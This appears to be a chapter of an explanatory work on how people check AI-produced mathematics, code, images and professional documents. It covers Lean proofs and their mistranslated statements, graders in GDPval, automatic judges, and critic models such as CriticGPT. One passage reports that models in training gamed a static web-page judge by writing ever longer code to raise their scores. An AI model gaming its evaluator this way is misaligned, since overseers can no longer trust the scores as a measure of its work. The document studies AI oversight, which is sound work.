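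The kernel checks long proofs in the same way, going through every step whether a professor, a search program or an AI system wrote it. A longer proof takes more computer time but hardly any more human time. An extreme example is the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November 2026. He had found it with the company's AI model Claude. At 200 lines an hour, the rate assumed earlier for careful reading of code, one person would need 85,000 hours to read it, or more than 40 working years. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof-checking programs had confirmed every step. A false step would have gone undetected only if all of these programs had missed it.

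### What the kernel leaves to people

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to judge five other things:

- *The statement*: does it mean the same as the theorem in ordinary language?
- *The definitions*: do the words in the statement have their usual meaning? The author may have defined some of them, and others come from a library.
- *The axioms*: what did the author assume without proof? Someone could add the theorem itself as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line.
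- *Open steps*: did the author leave anything unproved? The word `sorry` stands for a missing proof, and Lean accepts a file that contains it, with a warning.
- *Importance*: is the result new, and does it matter?

A Lean command lists every axiom behind a theorem and shows whether the proof depends on `sorry`, the placeholder for an unproved step. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so any others are easy to spot. But no command can check whether a formal statement matches what a mathematician had in mind.

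The Riemann hypothesis shows what this comparison involves. The zeta function takes a complex number s and returns another. The hypothesis is that if the function returns zero for s, and s is not one of the known cases −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. If someone forgets the exception for the known cases, the formal statement is false, since −2 does not have real part ½. Nobody will be able to prove it, so the mistake will probably be noticed.

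A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that in 2021 two mathematicians confirmed by computer that the Riemann hypothesis holds for all zeroes up to a certain height, which number in the trillions. If the formal statement covered only those zeroes, it would be true and provable, and the kernel would accept the proof even though the statement was not the Riemann hypothesis.

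Formal statements that a mistranslation has made easier are therefore more likely to be proved. In an invented example, an AI system tries to prove 1,000 formal statements, 50 of which are mistranslations. It proves 10% of the faithful statements, because they are hard, and half of the mistranslated ones, because many of those have become easy. The system ends up with proofs of 95 faithful statements and 25 mistranslated ones, so mistranslations make up 5% of the statements it tried but about 21% of those it proved.

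### A theorem about a number that does not exist

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give an example of a definition that goes wrong without any warning. In a simplified form, it concerns the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. There is no such number, because every n is n + 0. A mathematician who met this definition in a textbook would call it a mistake. In Lean it can look like this:

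```lean
noncomputable def smallest : Nat :=
  sInf {n : Nat | ∀ x y : Nat, x + y ≠ n}
```

The function `sInf` returns the least element of a set of natural numbers. A function in Lean has to return something for every input, so by convention `sInf` returns 0 for the empty set. The definition above therefore makes `smallest` equal to 0.

Bastounis and colleagues then define r as 1 / (`smallest` + 1), which equals 1, and Lean accepts a proof that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The theorem is true of the number 1, but the textbook's r does not exist. One can also prove in Lean that `smallest` equals 0, even though 0 is the sum of 0 and 0. To notice the problem, a reader has to know what `sInf` does with an empty set.

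The paper also proves that no program can decide, for every definition of this general kind, whether it refers to anything. A translator that never mistranslates would sometimes have to give no translation, and it could not always determine when. Because this result is about all possible definitions, it doesn't prevent a specialist from checking the few behind one particular theorem. The example above takes only a minute to check once someone points to the empty set.

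### How often translation goes wrong

Bastounis and colleagues describe a large automatic translation project that went badly. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations (definitions and theorems). Lean users then read some of the declarations. Meta had claimed that 56% of the target statements in one book were done, but Jack McCarthy could find none without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%. Brian Nugent found that the finished part of the algebraic geometry, about 60%, was exactly what Lean's main mathematics library, Mathlib, already contained.

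Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mainly with other AI systems. If McCarthy is right, every statement in that book that passed these checks was wrong. His figure comes from an online discussion and covers one book, so it gives no error rate for the whole collection or for newer systems. But it shows that 45,000 verified declarations can be of little use if nobody has compared them with the source.

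People who maintain formal statements also expect mistakes. On the page for Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of unsolved problems written in Lean, the maintainers ask contributors to link each statement to the paper, website or book it came from, and invite them to fix "misformalisations". The links make it easier for readers to compare each formal statement with its source.

Another precaution is to settle the statement before anyone looks for a proof. On a leaderboard run by Lean, each problem is a fixed statement with the placeholder `sorry`, which participants replace with a proof. The leading system, Axiom Prover, had solved 264 problems. People need to check each statement only once, however many systems attempt it, and a system can't make its task easier by changing the theorem.

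A mistaken definition in a shared library can affect later theorems that use it. One small project on Reservoir, where Lean users publish their packages, claims that even an adversarial AI agent cannot poison its proof library, because the kernel re-checks every contribution. Re-checking is a good defence against false proofs, but it does not catch a mistaken definition like `smallest`, which the kernel also accepts.

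### When the Lean proof is not the written proof

A Lean proof may not support the written proof that comes with it, even if the formal statement is right. Bastounis and colleagues show this with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1 because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead. At x = 0 the polynomial is 1, but the faulty version is −1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. A reader who relied on the Lean proof to check the written one would have accepted a wrong argument.

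The AI revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and no step compares its reasoning with the written proof's, so the two can differ. When the written proof is wrong, the AI can get its code accepted only by departing from it.

The same thing happened with a much more famous result. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced a solution to one of the seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose for million-dollar prizes. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question is whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's answer is that it can, in a finite time. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and another model then took 17 hours to formalise it. OpenAI published the Lean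 code and a written proof.

Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the paper with the Lean code and found differences. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function's derivatives up to order m, using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest Lean version is weaker because it needs derivatives up to order m + 5. For a different estimate, the Lean code proves a different bound with a different argument. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the mismatch was discovered only after two weeks of detailed checking, and that OpenAI confirmed it.

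The differences probably don't affect the answer. Anders Hansen, one of the paper's authors, thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean proof is good evidence that the theorem is true, but weak evidence that the argument in the 166 pages mathematicians are trying to read is correct. A reader who gets stuck at the lemma can't use the Lean code to fill in the missing step, because the code proves the theorem differently.

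Those pages are hard to read in any case. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper "is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field.

### Ten results and twelve statements

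A month before the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI released ten other results with Lean proofs, all found by an internal version of Astra. One result was a *non-sofic group*. A group is an algebraic structure that describes symmetries, and it is *sofic* if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it. The question of whether every group is sofic had been open since 1999. The written proofs of the ten results fill 249 pages. SiliconANGLE reported that, according to the repository, the Lean files contained no `sorry`.

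noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) counts twelve main formal statements in the release. A reader who trusts the kernel can compare these twelve with the claims in the manuscript and skip the other pages, at least to find out whether the results are true. But the twelve statements are only as good as the definitions they use. "There is a group that is not sofic" takes one line, and everything depends on what the Lean files mean by sofic. If the formal definition asked too much of a sofic group, non-sofic groups would be easy to find.

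OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens "needed to find solutions to these problems" at about $2,000. In a blog post of the same title, Willison (2026) took this to mean $2,000 per problem, but OpenAI's wording refers to the total for all ten, an average of about $200 each.

The $2,000 covers only the search for solutions. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model wrote the Lean proofs after that. OpenAI gives no cost for either stage or for its staff's time. As Willison points out, it also doesn't mention how much it spent on problems the model failed to solve. The figure therefore isn't a useful estimate of what a mathematician would pay for one new theorem that other people can check.

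Outside criticism of the August release has concerned credit more than correctness. OpenAI wrote that there had been no progress on the main result of the problems for at least ten years. The mathematician Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that two earlier papers showed work on sofic groups had not stalled. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to attribute the ideas properly in the manuscript, but he blamed the company's publicity for the exaggeration. OpenAI said it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and planned small updates. A Lean proof can't help settle a dispute over credit, because the proof would be the same whether or not someone else had done most of the work first.

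### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts, which form 372 families of related results. There were too few referees to check them all, which gave Lean proofs a practical importance. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most followed one fixed procedure and needed, on average, as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

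A few results did not follow that procedure. One proves that the zeta function has no zeroes in a certain region, a step towards the Riemann hypothesis. People edited the write-up of that proof to make it more readable. Another proves the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, a special class of geometric objects.

About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and admits that some results without Lean proofs could be faulty. It has promised to make corrections quickly and formalise more of the results. If each family has one main result, about 216 main results have no Lean proof. Checking those alone would take about 320 expert-days at First Proof's rate.

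OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after the release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to fix problems ranging from citations to the proofs themselves. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the withdrawn papers had no Lean proofs. A sign error is the kind of mistake that Lean's kernel catches, so using Lean might have saved people the work of finding this one.

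Nobody could have read all 722 manuscripts closely in a day, so the three withdrawals don't show that the error rate is low. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, and some proofs to contain errors that may be serious. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model did not solve. If the model wrote confident proofs for these that OpenAI later found to be wrong, seeing them would help referees decide how suspicious to be of the published ones.

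Some of the manuscripts are unpleasant to check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten, however, found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

News reports differ on whether outside experts had approved the collection. Engadget described the results as confirmed by OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group had advised OpenAI on how to publish the papers but had not endorsed the findings. The second account is more plausible, because the group could give that advice without checking the proofs.

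### People who checked only the statement

On 26 October, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the first half of another Clay problem, about the Yang–Mills theory that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The first half asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically sound. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page written proof private and asked a committee of five outside physicists to assess the result.

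The committee said it was satisfied on 10 November. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines, corresponded to the Yang–Mills problem. They published the code and said "we do not claim to fully understand" the long written proof. This is a new way to approve a mathematical result, in which the experts took responsibility for the statement and relied on Lean's kernel to check the steps.

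Their work took up to two weeks, although they did not have to follow the proof. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one sentence, but it is much harder to say precisely what it means for a quantum theory to exist, so the physicists had more definitions to assess. OpenAI chose the committee. Because the code is public, other people can repeat the comparison.

By late November, outsiders had examined these results to very different degrees:

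| Result | The steps | The formal statement | The written proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI, September) | Lean proof published | Hansen thinks it matches the problem | 166 pages, which differ from the Lean proof in places |
| October manuscripts (OpenAI) | Lean proofs for about 42% of main results | No endorsement by the advisory group | 3 withdrawn and 14 revised |
| Yang–Mills, first half (OpenAI, October) | Lean proof published | Five physicists confirmed that it matches | 1,147 pages, not yet public on 12 November |
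| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge, November) | Several independent programs confirmed them | No outside confirmation reported | A four-page note |
| Navier–Stokes (Alpöge and Buckmaster, November) | One part the proof depends on not yet released | No outside confirmation reported | 79 pages |

The last row is a separate, stronger claim about a fluid that nothing pushes from outside. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released it on the same day as the Riemann proof. The gaps in the third column for these two results come from Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. The gap for the Riemann proof does not mean that mathematicians doubted it. James Maynard of Oxford was 98% or 99% certain that it was correct.

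Alpöge could not explain all of it. He had chosen the approach, Claude had supplied key steps, and he warned in a footnote that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense". Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true as well as whether it is, partly because they may be able to use the ideas to solve other problems. Seventeen million lines of Lean are very poor for that purpose, so people still have to read and explain the proof.

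### Programs with proofs

A person can also use Lean to prove that a program meets its specification. The clinic's function for overlapping appointments passed three tests but was wrong for a fourth pair, whereas a proof covers every pair. Here is a corrected function with a formal specification. The proof would follow the last line.

```lean
def overlaps (s₁ e₁ s₂ e₂ : Nat) : Bool :=
  s₁ < e₂ && s₂ < e₁

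theorem overlaps_correct (s₁ e₁ s₂ e₂ : Nat)
    (h₁ : s₁ < e₁) (h₂ : s₂ < e₂) :
    overlaps s₁ e₁ s₂ e₂ = true ↔
      ∃ t, s₁ ≤ t ∧ t < e₁ ∧ s₂ ≤ t ∧ t < e₂
```

The theorem means that the function returns "true" exactly when some time t falls within both appointments. The clinic's original function could not have met this specification, because it returned "no" for appointments at 10–11 and 9–12, which both include the time 10. Anyone who tried to prove it correct would have found this case.

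The two conditions h₁ and h₂, which are easy to overlook, restrict the theorem to appointments that start before they end. Suppose the clinic also runs a sleep laboratory and uses whole hours on a 24-hour clock. One patient is booked from 23 to 1 and another from 0 to 2 on the same night, so both need the bed between midnight and one o'clock. The function checks whether 23 is less than 2 and, since it is not, reports no overlap. The proof is still valid because the theorem does not apply to an appointment that starts at 23 and ends at 1.

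The theorem also doesn't mention doctors, so for a clinic with two doctors, the proof would show that the function solves a different problem from the one the clinic has.

How much work a proof saves the evaluator depends on how long the specification is compared with the program. In this example the specification is longer than the function, so a programmer might as well read the function. A fast sorting program may have hundreds of lines, but its specification is short: the output must be in order and must contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. If someone forgets the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list can be proved to meet the specification, since an empty list is in order.

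Programmers may not notice that a specification is wrong. In the experiment by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, they missed about half of the incorrect assertions (small formal specifications). A proof can therefore move the error from the program, where tests might find it, to a specification that people approve too easily.

Mathematicians have an advantage in using machine-checked proofs because they often agree on a statement long before anyone can prove it. They have been discussing the Riemann hypothesis, for example, since 1859. Nobody has a similarly agreed statement of what a hospital's program for merging duplicate patient records should do. A programmer could specify that it must merge two records exactly when the name and date of birth are the same, and an AI system could prove that it does. Despite the proof, the program would merge the records of two different patients who share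 both.

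## Images, video, interfaces and professional documents

Finding out whether a picture is accurate or the figures on a slide are right can take much longer than seeing whether the picture is sharp or the slide is tidy. Visual outputs can still seem easier to judge than code or proofs, because people notice sharpness and tidiness at once.

### Four questions about one video

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system for a one-minute video that shows patients how to use an inhaler. The patient has to shake the inhaler, breathe out, press it while breathing in slowly, and then hold their breath. People can ask four questions about the result:

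| Question | What the answer depends on | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does it look good? | The video alone | Almost anyone, within seconds |
| Does it match the request? | The hospital's instructions | Someone who has the instructions and watches to the end |
| Is what it shows true? | How the inhaler works | A nurse or pharmacist |
| Did a machine make it? | Where the file came from | The hospital, but perhaps not a patient who finds the video online |

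An evaluator can quickly judge how a video looks because they need only the video itself. To judge whether it matches the request, whether it is true, or where it came from, they have to compare it with something outside it. For example, a beautifully lit video about using an inhaler can still teach patients to take their medicine badly if the person in it never breathes out before pressing the inhaler.

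The answers are also independent. An AI-made animation can show every step correctly, and a real film can show a careless patient doing them wrongly. The hospital therefore learns little about a video's accuracy from knowing that AI made it.

### Why video takes longer to judge

An evaluator can look over a picture in a few seconds, but a ten-minute video takes at least ten minutes to watch at normal speed. Watching it once for the visuals, once for the narration and once to compare it with the script takes half an hour.

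Looking at a sample of frames is faster, but it misses brief faults. If one second of a ten-minute video is wrong, 20 randomly chosen frames have only about a 3% chance of including it. Some faults don't appear in any single frame, such as steps in the wrong order or an inhaler that changes colour between scenes. An evaluator who checks for consistency has more to remember as the video gets longer, because ten scenes form 45 pairs that could contradict each other and twenty scenes form 190.

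Early image generators made errors that anyone could see, such as hands with six fingers or signs in meaningless letters. In February 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) still listed inaccurate text as a weakness of Google's video generator Veo 3 Preview. As developers fix such faults, a video about using an inhaler will show a readable label but may still leave out a step. Evaluators then have one less reason to look closely, much as referees lost a warning sign when AI systems began to write fluent mathematics.

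### Whether people can recognise synthetic media

A *deepfake* is AI-generated media that looks or sounds real, often made to deceive people. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024; preprint titled *As good as chance*) combined the results of 56 papers on how well people recognise deepfakes. Overall, people did about as well as they would have by guessing.

The team last searched for papers in October 2024, so the figures come from older generators. For *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, Somoray, Miller and Holmes searched only up to December 2023. They found that detection depended partly on the deepfake's quality and the viewer's familiarity with its subject, and that attempts to make people better at it had mixed results.

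*Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), a newer meta-analysis, is more encouraging about attempts to improve detection. In experiments that made such attempts, people were 62.2% accurate, considerably higher than in the analysis as a whole. Guessing between "real" and "fake" would give 50%.

Stockner and colleagues advise caution about how relevant these figures are in practice. One reason for caution is that when fakes are rare, most of the photos a person flags can be real. Suppose 50 of 1,000 profile photos are fake, and a person correctly classifies 62.2% of the fake ones and 62.2% of the real ones. The person flags about 31 fake photos and 359 real ones, so only 8% of the flagged photos are fake. The person misses the other 19 fakes.

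There is little evidence about the generators of 2026, because reviews cover only experiments that have already been published. People may do worse now that visible faults are rarer. Training people to look for a particular fault also stops helping once generators no longer produce it, so even the improvement to 62.2% may not last.

### How professionals grade slides and spreadsheets

Someone who asks an AI system for a spreadsheet knows that a machine made it but has to judge whether it is good enough to use. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) measured how professionals make this decision. GDPval is OpenAI's collection of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, with outputs that include slides, spreadsheets, design files and videos. In one task, an account manager prepares a price quote for medical equipment.

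Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience created the tasks. For 220 of the tasks, other people from the same occupation ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, using the original request and any reference files. OpenAI calculated how often these graders preferred a model's work to a human expert's. The graders could sometimes guess which was which, because some models' work had recognisable patterns and Grok's occasionally included the name "Grok".

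A comparison took over an hour on average. The first time graders judged work on a task, they needed 109 minutes, while an expert needed 404 minutes to do the task. Judging was therefore quicker than producing, but still took more than a quarter of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate what this means for someone who tries a model once, reviews the result and does the task themselves if it isn't good enough:

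expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

The model saves time only if w is greater than (M + R) / H, where w is the share of outputs that graders preferred to the expert's, M is the time the model takes, R is the time the review takes, and H is the time the person would need to do the task alone. When the model takes almost no time, this threshold is about 27%.

| Model | Preferred to the expert's work | Model's speed compared with the expert's | Speed including review and rework |
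|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

With GPT-5, the total is 360 minutes instead of 404: about 5 for the model, 109 for the review and an average of 246 for rework. The calculation is unfavorable to the models because it assumes that the person redoes everything that isn't better than an expert's work. When other experts looked at the GPT-5 outputs that had lost, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". But the calculation also leaves out the harm from accepting a disastrous mistake, and the experts rated roughly 3% of the losing outputs as catastrophic.

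### What agreement between graders means

Pairs of graders averaged 71% on a measure of agreement that gave a pair 1 for the same verdict, ½ if only one of them called a tie, and 0 if they preferred opposite sides. Graders who picked sides by coin toss would average 50%, so 71% is modest agreement. About 23% of the second ratings of GPT-5's losses favored the model's work.

OpenAI's automatic grader, which ran on GPT-5, agreed with the human graders 66% of the time. It agreed with them less on outputs from OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because AI models tend to favour their own outputs. People also agreed with each other less about the stronger models, whose work was harder to tell from an expert's. The automatic grader had no internet access and struggled with sounds other than speech. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from automatic grading and still recommends human graders.

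Newer automatic judges agree with people at similar or somewhat higher rates. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons from GDPval, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 84%. *ACE* (2026), which presents an AI slide editor, compared GPT-5.5's verdicts with those of 26 non-experts. GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority in 80% of 41 cases on which version followed the request better, and in 76% of 37 cases on which looked better. These figures exclude ties, so they are not comparable with GDPval's.

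Brand and Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, object that little is known about how GDPval's graders compared outputs. The graders may have judged as a paying client would, or they may have relied on superficial features. Appearance did affect the results. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was particularly good at formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was particularly accurate. When OpenAI told GPT-5 to convert its files into images and inspect them before submitting, serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%, and graders preferred its work five percentage points more often. The instructions also asked for other checks, so formatting may not explain the whole gain. Preferring tidy slides isn't necessarily a mistake, since a client may also have good reasons to care about layout.

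Another objection is that GDPval's tasks come with all the information needed to do them. In an office, a reviewer may have to know the company's policies, or remember what the client said last month, to notice that a polished proposal is wrong.

People may judge outputs more accurately by comparing two side by side than by scoring each one separately. *JudgmentBench* (2026) used pairs of outputs constructed to differ in quality. People favoured the better output 66.9% of the time when they compared the two directly and 54.2% of the time when they scored each one against a list of criteria. But a comparison can't show whether the better output is good enough to use.

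### Experts who agreed and were wrong

Agreement is also a poor substitute for a gold label. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 experts predicted the results of 50 *A/B tests*, in which a company randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a web page and measures which works better, for example by counting sales.

The experts were right 48.5% of the time, and a majority vote got 24 of the 50 tests right. They did no better when they were confident. Yet they agreed with each other far more often than chance would explain. If ρ is the correlation between the verdicts of n experts, their votes contain about as much information as

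n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With n = 15 and ρ = 0.54, this is about 1.8. The experts shared the same ideas about what makes a page successful, so asking more of them added little.

Fifty tests are too few to rule out that these experts have a slight ability to pick winners. GDPval's graders were probably right more often, because noticing a wrong total in a spreadsheet is easier than predicting what visitors will do. But the graders' 71% agreement doesn't show how often they were right.

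### What a running web page reveals

Some faults in a web page are much easier to find by using the page than by reading its code. Suppose a clinic asks an AI system for a booking page, and part of the code looks like this:

```html
<button id="book">Book appointment</button>
<script>
  document.getElementById("booking").onclick = saveAppointment;
</script>
```

The script looks for something called `booking`, but the button is called `book`, so the button appears on the page but does nothing. A programmer could overlook the mismatch, and a screenshot would not show it. A receptionist who has never seen any code would find the fault by clicking the button once.

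*The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team used this advantage to build an automatic judge. The first version, a *static judge*, read the code and looked at screenshots. It scored each page on a checklist averaging 26 items, such as function, content and layout. Checklists also helped the human evaluators, who agreed with each other more and were less inclined to prefer impressive pages that didn't work.

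The static judge ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But on individual comparisons between two models' pages, its reported agreement with people was only 34% to 41%, though this may partly depend on how ties were counted. Because errors on single pages partly cancel out in a ranking, a judge can be useful for ranking models and still be a poor guide for someone who has to accept or reject one page.

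The static judge was also easy to game. During training, models learned to write longer and longer code because it raised their scores. The team therefore built an *interactive judge*, which works in three stages:

1. An AI model reads the request and information about the page, then writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form.
2. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records what happens.
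3. Another AI model compares frames from the recording, together with the code, with the checklist.

Models trained with this judge got higher test scores than models trained with either of two static versions of it, and their code did not keep getting longer. In a separate experiment, the team had a partly trained model write four pages for each request and used the judge to select pages for further training. The model's score on the team's own human-evaluation benchmark rose from 78 to 84. The team did not test pages selected in another way, so some of the gain may come from the extra training itself.

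The judge plans all its actions in advance, because letting an agent decide what to do after each click would cost more and allow mistakes to build up. Like a human tester, it can therefore miss a fault that appears only after an action it didn't plan.

### Comparing a drawing with its original

Showing the result also helps when an AI system writes code to draw a picture. *Vision2Code* (Periasami, Wang and Dhingra, 2026) asked models to write programs that would redraw 539 images, such as charts, geometric figures and circuit diagrams. About 90% of the programs produced an image. Two AI judges then compared each image with the original and scored it from 0 to 5.

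To test the judges, four people each rated 180 of the drawings. The table shows how closely the automatic scores correlated with the average human rating, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Automatic score | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| SSIM, a comparison of pixel patterns | −0.05 |
| DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity | 0.69 |
| AI judges with the same criteria for all images | 0.79 and 0.81 |
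| AI judges with criteria for each kind of image | 0.84 and 0.85 |

Specific criteria helped both judges, but only by 0.04 to 0.05. Most of the improvement over pixel comparison came from using an AI judge at all. The exact weights of the criteria hardly mattered, but capping the total score for a serious error mattered more. A hypothetical chart that scores 5 for layout, labels and colours but 1 for its values would average 4 out of 5, although it is useless to anyone who needs the values.

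Periasami and colleagues also planted one error in each of 71 almost perfect drawings. One judge failed to lower its score for the affected criterion in 6 cases, and the other in 3. The errors they overlooked included a missing bar in a chart and a missing right-angle mark in a geometric figure.

The judges achieved these low miss rates with the advantage of seeing the correct image next to the altered one. An evaluator who asks for a new diagram has no original to compare it with. The judges were also AI systems, so the test gives no false positive rate for people.

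### Errors that take a chemist to see

A drawing can look right to most people and still contain an error that a specialist would notice. Chemists draw cyclohexane, a common solvent, as a plain hexagon. Benzene, which causes cancer, is a hexagon with three extra lines for its double bonds. If an AI system leaves out those lines in a safety leaflet about benzene, it has drawn cyclohexane instead. A designer would see nothing wrong with the drawing, which might even look cleaner than the correct version.

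Models made this kind of error in Vision2Code, where their chemistry drawings often lacked double or triple bonds or showed the wrong atoms. One judge gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite an average of 4.71 out of 5 on one set of charts but 0.73 on chemistry. One of the AI judges missed a planted change to a chemical bond, even though it had the correct drawing for comparison. Vision2Code did not test how often chemists and other people catch such errors, so the size of the specialists' advantage remains unclear.

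Other formats can make these errors easier to find. If the AI system also gives the molecule in a standard chemical notation, software can work out its formula, which is C₆H₆ for benzene and C₆H₁₂ for cyclohexane. A person checking the leaflet then doesn't have to count lines in a drawing, but still has to know which substance the leaflet is about.

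## Using AI to help people judge AI outputs

A clinic keeps its patient leaflets in a directory called `/safedir`. It asks an AI system for a function that opens a file only if the file is in that directory, and gets this:

```python
import os

def open_leaflet(path):
    full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
    if full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return open(full_path)
    raise PermissionError("This file is not available.")
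```

The function works out the file's full path and checks whether it starts with `/safedir`. It correctly refuses `/wages.txt`, but it opens `/safedir_old/wages.txt`, which is in a different directory whose name starts with the same letters. A hurried programmer could easily miss this mistake, since the check reads almost exactly like the request.

To help the programmer judge the function, one AI model could list possible errors in it, or two models could debate whether it is safe. Developers could also train the model that writes the function to give explanations that are easier to check.

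### A critic that points to possible errors

A *critic* is a model that reads a request and an output and comments on possible errors. The clinic's function follows an example in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The critic in that example quoted the solution's check and warned that users could get around it with similarly named directories or with symbolic links, which redirect from one location to another.

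The programmer still has to decide whether each comment is right, whether it matters and what to do about it. Here the warning was right, but the suggested fix was incomplete. The critic recommended `commonpath` "or a more robust method". `commonpath` compares whole directory names, so it would keep people out of `/safedir_old`, but it does not follow links. If someone put a link to the wages file inside `/safedir`, the function would still open the file unless the code resolved links first.

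OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that evaluators found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques. McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, later tested critiques of code from real requests to ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell which critiques had found it. The team used these ratings to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, with RLHF. By a rough extrapolation, this training reduced missed bugs as much as a thirtyfold increase in pre-training compute would have.

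For comparison, other contractors reviewed the code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review. They caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT. The team thinks this was mainly because the contractors wrote fewer comments, and secondarily because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries.

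Contractors preferred the critic model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code containing ChatGPT's own errors. A rater had already noticed each of those errors, so this result doesn't show whether the critic finds errors that people overlook.

In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When people re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

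The critic found errors that the first rater had missed, but this does not mean it made reviewers four times as good at finding errors, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and a critique may persuade the reviewer who reads it. In about three quarters of the flagged answers, the reviewer could not confirm a substantial problem.

AI critics can mislead people by inventing bugs. Critiques that listed more problems included more real bugs, but also more invented bugs and trivial complaints. When contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than reviews by people alone. The contractors often deleted comments but less often added any, so they could easily overlook bugs that CriticGPT had missed.

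The study measured the quality of the critiques but not how often people with a critic accepted wrong code, which is the false positive rate that matters to the clinic. Most of the programs were short, and the team did not investigate bugs spread over many lines.

### A debate in front of a human judge

In a *debate*, two models defend opposite answers and a person decides which is right. One model would argue that the clinic's function is safe and the other that it isn't. The second model might point to `/safedir_old/wages.txt`. The first might reply that the server has no such directory, and the second that somebody could create one while making a backup. The programmer then has to decide whether this possibility matters.

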